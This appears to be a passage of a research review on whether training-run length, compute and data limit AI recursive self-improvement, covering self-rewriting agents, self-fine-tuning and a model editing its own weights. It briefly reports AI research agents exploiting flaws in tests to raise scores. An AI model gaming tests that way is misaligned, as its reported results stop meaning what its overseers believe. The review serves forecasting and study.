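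The spreadsheet leaves out two things that would change the result in opposite directions. One is training each new model from scratch. In the spreadsheet, the company keeps training the same AI, so its earlier training still counts. The researcher Ege Erdil made a version in which every new model has to start again, but the note does not give its results. A simple calculation suggests that progress would be slower. Starting on day 60, with half of its chips and algorithms four times as efficient, the company would need 50 days to train a new model as good as the original. The new model would pull ahead only after that.

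The other omission is any gain that doesn't require long training, such as running the AI more efficiently (so the same chips can run more copies) or improving its post-training. Forethought says these gains might allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining from scratch. If so, the times in the table are too long.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The estimates of a 20% delay and a 200% delay differ mainly because they assume that training runs begin to get shorter at different times. Forethought's formula assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that companies shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet instead models a sudden jump to research that is ten times as fast, when the latest run has still taken 100 days. In 2025, a three-month run was a fairly small part of the one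 to two years between a company's frontier models, but if software doubles every month, a 100-day run lasts for more than three doublings.

In the spreadsheet, the company with retraining also has only half as many chips for research as the company without it, so part of the longer delay comes from having fewer chips rather than from waiting.

How suddenly automation arrives therefore matters. Anthropic describes handing over AI development a piece at a time, which fits gradual automation better, though it doesn't show that training runs are getting shorter.

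Companies may shorten their runs anyway, because of a trade-off that *The longest training run* describes for computer hardware. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better hardware and train for less time. The same reasoning applies to algorithms if a run has to finish with the method it began with. If methods improve at an exponential rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date has effective compute proportional to

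L · e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. When software doubles every month, g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month, and the best length for a run is 1.44 months, or 44 days. A run of 100 days becomes too long once software doubles more often than about every 69 days.

A company that had reached monthly doublings gradually would thus have had good reason to shorten its latest training run to around 44 days. Forethought tried starting points of 30 and 100 days, and 44 is closer to 30, so a twofold delay seems more likely than a threefold one. If the jump to monthly doublings came without warning, the company would have had no time to shorten its runs, and the threefold delay would apply.

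### Whether training time can keep shrinking

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) makes a similar argument about training data. It accepts that good data will become harder to produce once AI surpasses human experts, but argues that this will slow every stage by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each step can still be shorter than the one before.

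This reasoning works only if the handicap is proportional to research time, rather than a fixed amount of added time. Suppose that four successive generations of AI need 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months of research. A 50% handicap turns these into 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each is still half as long as the last. Adding a three-month training run to every generation turns them into 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. Later generations would approach three months but never go below it, so the company's pace would level off at almost four generations a year.

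The claim that retraining only delays acceleration therefore depends on training time falling along with research time. In Forethought's formula, training time falls without limit, which eventually becomes hard to believe. Shortening a 100-day run to less than a day requires halving it seven times. At six doublings of software per halving, that takes 42 doublings, or an improvement of about four trillion times. A company could use more of its gains to shorten training, but it would then have fewer left to improve the model.

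Halving the computation also might not halve the training time, because the steps of gradient descent must run one after another. If a new method lets a model learn more from each token, training needs fewer steps and finishes sooner. But if the gain comes from a smaller network, the number of steps may stay the same. Each step then takes less arithmetic, so the chips spend a larger share of their time passing numbers to one another. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread training across enough chips.

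Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies this point to research as a whole. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment includes calculations that must happen in order, and only something like a faster chip can shorten those. Very large numbers of AI researchers would also tend to duplicate one another's work, as Lambert argued. A company can therefore use only a limited amount of research effort well at any given time.

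Trammell's model has three possible outcomes, depending on how fast this limit rises. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts of an explosion stand. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology improves, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. This third outcome would contradict Forethought's conclusion, although the length of training runs would be only part of the reason. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but says that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

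A further problem is that a company may not be able to exchange better algorithms for less computation. In the usual model, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training computation T, so C = A · T. If A doubles and T halves, C stays the same, and this is the exchange that Forethought's sixth doubling requires. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. As an extreme illustration they offer

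C = min(A, T) · T,

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. If algorithms are already good enough that A is larger than T, this reduces to C = T². Halving the computation then cuts capability to a quarter, however much better the algorithms become. A company in this position could not shorten its runs without making its models worse. With a fixed stock of chips, it could not make them much better either, unless it let the runs grow longer.

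The real situation is presumably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If computing stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds. Still, Forethought's article on data suggests that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training computation stayed constant, and that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". This possible slowdown is a greater threat to the fast view than the months a company spends waiting for a run to finish.

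### Retraining as a delay in the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models self-improvement mathematically as a system with delayed feedback. The system is a whole research operation, which may include people. The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, including time for training, testing and deployment.

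Burtsev asks what happens to a small lead, such as an AI that is slightly better than it would otherwise have been at that date. The answer depends on a reproduction number

R = χa / σ,

where a measures how much a better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain which survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. The idea resembles the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people that each patient infects. If v is the speed of progress and ξ is the size of the lead, then

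dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vσR · ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because an AI that is further ahead faces harder problems. The second adds the research gains from the lead at a time τ earlier. Whatever the length of this delay, the two terms cancel when R is 1 and the lead is constant, while the lead grows when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. So in this model, as in Forethought's, retraining cannot stop an acceleration that would otherwise have happened.

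The delay has a large influence on speed, however. If the lead grows as e^(λt), the equation becomes

λ + vσ = vσR · e^(−λτ).

As research gets faster, vσ becomes so large that λ is negligible beside it. That leaves R · e^(−λτ) = 1, or λ = ln R / τ. A lead can therefore grow by a factor of R once per delay and no faster. Solving the equation for R = 1.5 gives these growth factors for a lead over one year:

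| Research speed (vσ, per year) | No delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 148 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.25 |

With slow research the delay makes little difference, but with research ten times as fast, it reduces growth from a factor of 148 to a doubling. In Forethought's table, too, retraining slowed progress most where it would otherwise have been fastest. The effect is much larger here because Burtsev keeps the delay constant, whereas Forethought lets training runs get shorter. If the whole delay fell from half a year to 44 days, the upper limit in the last row would rise from 2.25 to about 29. But a company would have to speed up testing and deployment as much as training, because all three are part of the delay.

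Burtsev simulated the model in several scenarios, which all have a delay of half a year and differ only in the strength of the feedback, a. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of what current research methods can reach. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence at about the human level) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI, far above it) at 0.8.

| Feedback strength (a) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
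|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The dates deserve little weight because the 24 years in the first row come from expert surveys that predate 2026, and Burtsev says that no data yet determine how strong the feedback is or how fast progress gets harder. The scenarios also don't isolate the effect of the delay. The delay varies only in a separate set of simulations about competition between laboratories and countries, where research effort and the sharing of ideas vary too.

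In the last row, the step from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, which is less than the 0.5-year delay. This is possible because improvements in Burtsev's model feed back into research continuously. Each day, research benefits from the progress made half a year earlier, and those daily benefits keep growing during a steep climb. Real training runs deliver their improvements only when they finish. A company that trained one model at a time, in half-year runs, might have no new model during those 0.45 years. Several overlapping runs would come closer to Burtsev's continuous flow, but each would get only a share of the chips.

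The threshold result could also fail in practice. It holds for small leads while conditions change slowly, and it treats R and τ as independent. A long delay might reduce R if some improvements are out of date by the time a new model can use them. The delay would then affect whether progress accelerates as well as how fast.

In all of Burtsev's scenarios where R rises above 1, it later falls back below 1, because progress becomes harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods. A new architecture or training method could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

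## Whether a model can improve itself without full retraining

A finished model can improve without a new pretraining run. Developers or the model itself can rewrite its scaffold, developers can fine-tune it on data it has written, and in one recent experiment a model edited its own weights. Each method takes hours or days instead of months. If the gains compounded, so that each change made the next one larger or quicker to find, the length of a pretraining run would matter much less. The gains so far are real but often shrink after a few rounds, and no experiment has clearly shown them compounding.

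### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Much of the later work followed the approach of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the self-modifying coding agent from 2025. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the DGM instead tests new versions of itself on programming tasks and uses the scores to choose which to develop further.

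All this testing takes time. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system called ELITE that leaves it out. The language model stays fixed and only the scaffold changes. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness.
2. It writes each improvement into a separate copy of the agent.
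3. Automatic checks discard any copy that doesn't run or lacks a required part.
4. The model compares the code of the remaining copies and rewrites the compatible changes into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes a stricter set of checks, which include a short trial of its tools. Otherwise the old one stays.

ELITE receives no scores on programming tasks during its ten rounds. Ren and colleagues compared it with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a later system that judges a version by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM guided their search with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software jobs. For the final test, the researchers evaluated all three systems on the same 60 tasks and on two benchmarks that none of them had used.

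| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tokens used to improve | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 2.9 billion | 43 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 2.1 billion | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 80 million | 5 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro the three final scores differ by fewer than two tasks out of 60. On the other two benchmarks the DGM and HGM gained almost nothing, so most of the changes they found helped only with the tasks they practised on. ELITE's gain also shrank, from about 26 points to 9 and 5. The jump from 60.0% to 85.6% is therefore a poor measure of how much better the agent became at programming in general.

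Most of ELITE's gain also came from its first successful update, which raised the agent from 60.0% to 81.7% in a run that Ren and colleagues later scored round by round. Four more updates added five points in total, or three tasks, and the score fell twice along the way. One update combined two changes, one that let the agent read a command's full output and one that showed it whether the command had failed. An agent without such features has obvious faults to repair, but only a limited number of them.

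The gains came more evenly when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Some improvements remained useful when Ren and colleagues moved a scaffold to a different model. A company that replaced its model would therefore not have to rebuild its scaffold from scratch.

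### Whether a better research agent improves itself faster

Skill at fixing software is only a rough guide to skill at improving AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, aimed more directly at the second. Their system, AIDE², has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, for example the accuracy of a small machine-learning model, and edits the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The grade of a research agent *a* is its average result over T tasks,

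g(*a*) = (1/T) · Σ *r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the score of its solution to task *t* on data that the agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises this grade. Since every version has the same budget, a higher grade means that the agent uses its money better, not that it has more of it.

The main run lasted eight days. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, between steps 2 and 85, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four benchmarks not used in the run, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the training set. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

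Several of the changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final agent divided its effort among five strategies. The final agent also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited flaws in the test fell from 55% to 32%, although selecting agents by score might be expected to raise it.

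The hand-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. It rewrote the improved agents, but their improvement had no effect on how well it did the next rewrite. This was therefore not yet recursive self-improvement in the sense of a change that makes the next change easier.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call the ignition test. They compared the self-improved agent from step 47 with the hand-built agent by having each run the outer loop. Each agent completed three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the hand-built one took about 40. But they call the result inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few, and more would have cost too much.

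Both averages are also very close to the main run's 0.778, so the model, the tasks and the fixed budget may together set a ceiling near 0.78. If so, a better improver would reach the ceiling sooner but not raise it, and the gains would not compound.

### What checking costs

Almost all of these systems spend far more on testing changes than on inventing them. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the difference in *The RSI Tax*. They gave agents a stream of 105 software repository tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, using two different models with fixed weights. They counted the tokens used to do the tasks separately from those used to improve the agent, and called the latter the RSI (recursive self-improvement) tax.

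The three methods that test their changes used between 1.1 and 3.9 times as many tokens on improvement as on the tasks themselves. Checking accounted for 74.8% of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI, or roughly 48% to 61% of all tokens when the tasks are included. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept, and only 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

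Zhang and colleagues compared these three methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the model revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens about what had gone wrong, and the agent used the new note without any test. The simpler method was at least as accurate as the other three in every setting and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, it was 4.7 percentage points more accurate and used 3.6% more tokens.

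The differences in accuracy are small. On one stream the note beat Meta-Harness by a single task out of 89. The difference in cost is much too large to be due to chance, but the set-up favoured cheap methods. In the repository tasks the agents lost everything they had learned after every 15 tasks, so an expensive improvement could be used on only a few tasks. A company that serves millions of users could spread the same cost over far more work.

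Leaving out checks is risky. In ELITE's first successful round, one of the seven modified copies solved only 3.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4%, slightly worse than the starting agent. More careful screening can also help an agent on unfamiliar tasks. RRSI rejects changes that look tailored to a particular benchmark, which raised scores on benchmarks outside the practice set by up to 4.3 points, according to *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. A self-improving system therefore has to run many checks, or some of its changes will do harm.

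### Fine-tuning on data the model writes

Changes to a scaffold leave the model's own knowledge and skills as they were. Fine-tuning goes deeper, and a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it much lighter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Instead of adjusting every number in a matrix W, LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

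W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The computer must still run the whole model during training, but it has far fewer numbers to adjust and store. This suits experiments that need hundreds of small training runs.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. Software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on these statements, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model trains on the self-edits that produced the best copies, and the cycle repeats. The model therefore practises writing training data, which is closer to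 improving its ability to improve than practising problem-solving, as in STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own correct solutions.

Zweiger and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights, which answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. Fine-tuning on its own statements raised this to 39.7% before the model was trained to write them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of SEAL. Using statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, resulted in 46.3%. Further rounds of SEAL helped less, probably because the model had settled into a style that broke each passage into simple facts.

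In a second test, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. Settings designed by people worked every time, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

SEAL is slow for its size because it must fine-tune a copy of the model and test it with questions to judge each self-edit. This takes 30 to 45 seconds, while a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take at least two hours if the tests ran one after another.

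A more serious problem is forgetting. Many facts and skills share the same weights, so changing them to store a new passage can damage what the model learned before. When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model a series of passages and kept every change, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the model did not collapse here. A follow-up, *STABLE* (2025), adds a gate to SEAL that measures the effect of each edit and accepts, rejects or scales it down. The gate can protect old knowledge, but it requires another test for every edit and works partly by letting the model change less.

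Remembering passages also falls short of improving at AI research, which newer work trains models to do. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes Frontis-MA1, a model that learns to write, debug and optimise machine-learning programs from the results of running code. A model with this skill could help fine-tune itself or build its successor. But the survey finds that studies have not yet established a full mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

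### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can make useful changes to its own weights, even though no labels show what each weight does. They tested Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a Python session in which it could change any number in most of its matrices. It could run itself up to 20 times to test a change or to read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. Software blocked gradient descent and every other kind of training.

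In one session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens before finishing but that 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its hidden states in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the average difference between them, a direction *u*. After several edits to late layers had made things worse, it changed two matrices in layer 8 by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 · *uu*ᵀW.

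The term *uu*ᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output along *u*, so the edit weakens that part by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 new problems, with eight attempts at each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In later sessions, the software also tested each edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. It was even simpler, adding 0.5 to one type of setting throughout the network's linear-attention layers, which pass information along the text in compressed form.

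Every session began with the original weights, and each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one. The improvements therefore didn't build on one another, although reports of this result often mention a gain over eight rounds, which suggests that they did. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. The second session produced a gain of 4.0 points, and the eighth produced the gain of 6.6. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model work on itself again, which would test whether improvements compound.

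The edit seems to have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Fewer answers ran out of tokens afterwards. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit, while the edited model stopped and answered. Developers already have other ways to handle this fault, such as software that cuts off a model's reasoning at a set length and makes it answer.

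Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion model made edits that left it unable to solve any test problem, then withdrew them all just before the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. Both models that damaged themselves had been adding random noise to their weights, while the largest model measured something first and dropped edits that failed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size. One family of models and a handful of sessions can't establish a trend, but larger models plausibly run better experiments on themselves.

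Fan and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-weight model to repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The damaged copy solved no problems. The model found the damaged matrix, whose largest weight was 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy scored 33.0% on new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The damage was unusually easy to spot, and most of what a developer would like to improve in a model does not stand out this way.

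Each of the most successful sessions took a few hours on a single GPU. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining, but a small fine-tuning run can use just as little. Direct editing has therefore not yet reduced the compute needed for self-improvement. It might matter more if models learned to make changes that fine-tuning cannot.

### Why the gains level off

Any loop of this kind needs some way to tell good output from bad. When a model judges its own output, its mistakes get into the training data. Suppose that the model solves a fraction *p* of some problems, and that the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

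*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 82% of the answers it accepts are right on problems that the model solves half the time, but only 33% are right on problems that it solves one time in ten. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the model produces many more wrong answers on hard problems, so the data are worst where it has the most to learn.

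A program that never accepts a wrong answer has *b* = 0 and avoids the problem. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found across the research literature that self-improvement works best with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, and worst when the model judges its own answers. Such a model probably has the same misconceptions when judging as when answering, so it is most likely to accept the errors it makes most often. Training on those errors then makes them more frequent.

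The second cause is loss of diversity. If a model uses an unusual method in one answer out of 1,000 and then trains on 1,000 of its answers, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the method does not appear among them. The next version then has no example of it to learn from and will probably use it less. Over many rounds, the common methods crowd out the rare ones, including some that the model would have needed for harder problems. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects this with model collapse, the decline that Shumailov and others found when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. It also cites a result by Dohmatob and others that even a very small share of model-generated data can stop larger training sets from helping.

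Model-written data can also help a model learn. In SEAL, the model learned more from its own statements than from the original passage. Those statements restated information from outside the model, and SEAL used questions with known answers to select which ones to keep. Collapse is a greater danger when a model's output replaces outside information than when it helps the model absorb that information.

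The third cause is the base model itself. A better scaffold can stop an agent from wasting its abilities, and a small edit can stop a model from repeating itself, but these fixes bring no further gains once the waste is gone. That would explain why ELITE's first update brought over 80% of its total gain. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that researchers still disagree about whether gains made while a model is answering come from new strategies or only from abilities it already had.

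These small experiments may understate how much a model can improve without full retraining. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built its models on the same base for 18 months, reinforcement learning improved that base model far more than any experiment described here improved its own. But OpenAI had much more computing power, and engineers who could devise new tasks and methods when the old ones stopped working. For a self-improvement loop to do the same without people, the AI would have to do the engineers' work as well as supply the training data.

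### The introspection threshold

In the same July 2026 paper, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a deeper reason for the levelling off. They begin with the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He believed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He also concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs both working machinery and a description of that machinery.

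Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that a similar threshold separates self-improvement that can continue from self-improvement that fades. To cross it, a system would need introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose changes to itself. Their mathematical starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem. It concerns any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, and it states that some program *e* does exactly the same thing as its transformed version:

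φₑ = φ_f(e),

where φₑ is the function that program *e* computes. One consequence is that a program can obtain its own complete source code and carry out any computation on it. The simplest examples are quines, short programs that print their own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer, so that it can examine its own behaviour and then modify any part of itself.

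The construction proves that introspective programs can exist. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Neither result is specific to language models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review experiments on real models and conclude that the models have only "quasi-introspection", because they have incomplete access to their own workings and can do only limited computation per step. They state that this is a judgement about how present models are built and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They cannot say how far away the threshold is, because nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity.

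The result about undecidable improvements does not rule out self-improvement, because a developer only needs to find some changes that help, not judge every possible change. Human engineers are subject to the same mathematical limit and find improvements by testing, as AIDE² did.

Self-improvement also probably doesn't require anything close to complete self-knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that it does within their formal setting, where a system must be able to modify every relevant part of itself. But Fan's model improved by 6.6 points using 20 runs of itself and a few measurements. Gradient descent doesn't require understanding what the weights mean, and people have used it for years to build better models without being able to explain how the old ones worked. An AI that writes training code for its successor could do the same. If a self-knowledge threshold exists, it mainly hinders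 a model that tries to redesign its own internals.

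## Whether experiment computing and data limit automated AI research

Shorter training runs would not remove the limits that computing and data place on automated AI research. Even if retraining a model cost nothing, an AI system would still have to test its ideas, because researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will help. These tests need chips, and an AI system that does the work of ten thousand researchers would not automatically have more chips to run them on. It may also lack the data to learn some of the skills that research requires.

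### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI systems then start doing the work of another 900 researchers. The company now has ten times as much research labour but the same amount of compute for experiments.

If labour can fully replace compute, progress might depend on the average of the two, which is (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5 times the old pace. The extra researchers make up for the missing chips by thinking harder about which ideas to test, designing smaller experiments and stopping failures early. If labour can't replace compute at all, progress depends on whichever is scarcer. Here that is compute, which hasn't grown, so the company has ten times as many ideas but still tests 100 a month and goes no faster.

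Economists call inputs substitutes when one can easily take the place of the other, and complements when it can't. A common middle case is the Cobb–Douglas form,

progress ∝ Lᵃ × Kᵇ,

where L is labour, K is experiment compute, and *a* and *b* add up to 1. If both exponents are ½, ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast. If *a* is only ⅓, it makes progress 2.2 times as fast.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. It equals 1 in the Cobb–Douglas form, is higher for substitutes and lower for complements. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum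 from a more general formula,

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The same formula gives the speed for smaller increases in labour:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

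With ten times the labour, the speeds in the rows differ by less than a factor of two, so a company could multiply its research labour by ten, measure the result and still have little idea of its maximum speed. Forethought puts estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy between −1.2 and −0.15, which correspond to maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times the present one.

### Evidence from four laboratories

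Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the relative price of compute halves and a company responds by using twice as much of it per employee, the elasticity is 1. Their first estimate was 2.58, meaning that a company would use about six times as much and that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

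Their second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing. As models grow, a test close to the size of the largest model takes more computation, so what matters may be the number of such tests a company can run:

E = research compute / training compute of the company's models.

If computing halves in price but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, each frontier-size experiment costs five times as much. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still shifted spending from staff to compute, as would be expected if the experiments were essential. The elasticity was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they also get more frontier-size experiments.

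The two estimates have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of progress as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A. With the number of chips fixed, growth is explosive if

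- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1;
- φ + *a*λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1;
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1.

With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, for example, the first sum is 1.2 and growth explodes. With the same values in the Cobb–Douglas case and *a* = ⅓, the sum is 0.67 and growth doesn't explode. Whitfill and Wu find the third condition implausible whatever the other values are, because if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off explosive growth without AI.

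Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to show which of their estimates is right. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which would put the ratio of research to training compute at about nine, if nothing else counts as training. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates, because they depend on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

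The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in a different way, it fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Allowing for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

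Better data would hardly remove the larger difficulty: none of these companies ever had ten times as much labour on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI agents could replace the human researchers in these experiments, which would cost less. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *RSIGym* (2026), a test bed for agents, already lets an experimenter change an AI researcher's total budget without changing the rest of the task.

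The few results with agents suggest that the agents' own weaknesses limit them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on much faster chips with OpenAI's agent Codex, three times each, and the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design limited the agent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, well below the spending at which human work stopped producing gains. Because a poor experimenter gains little from extra computing power, neither test shows how much a very good experimenter would need.

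### Whether experiments have to be large

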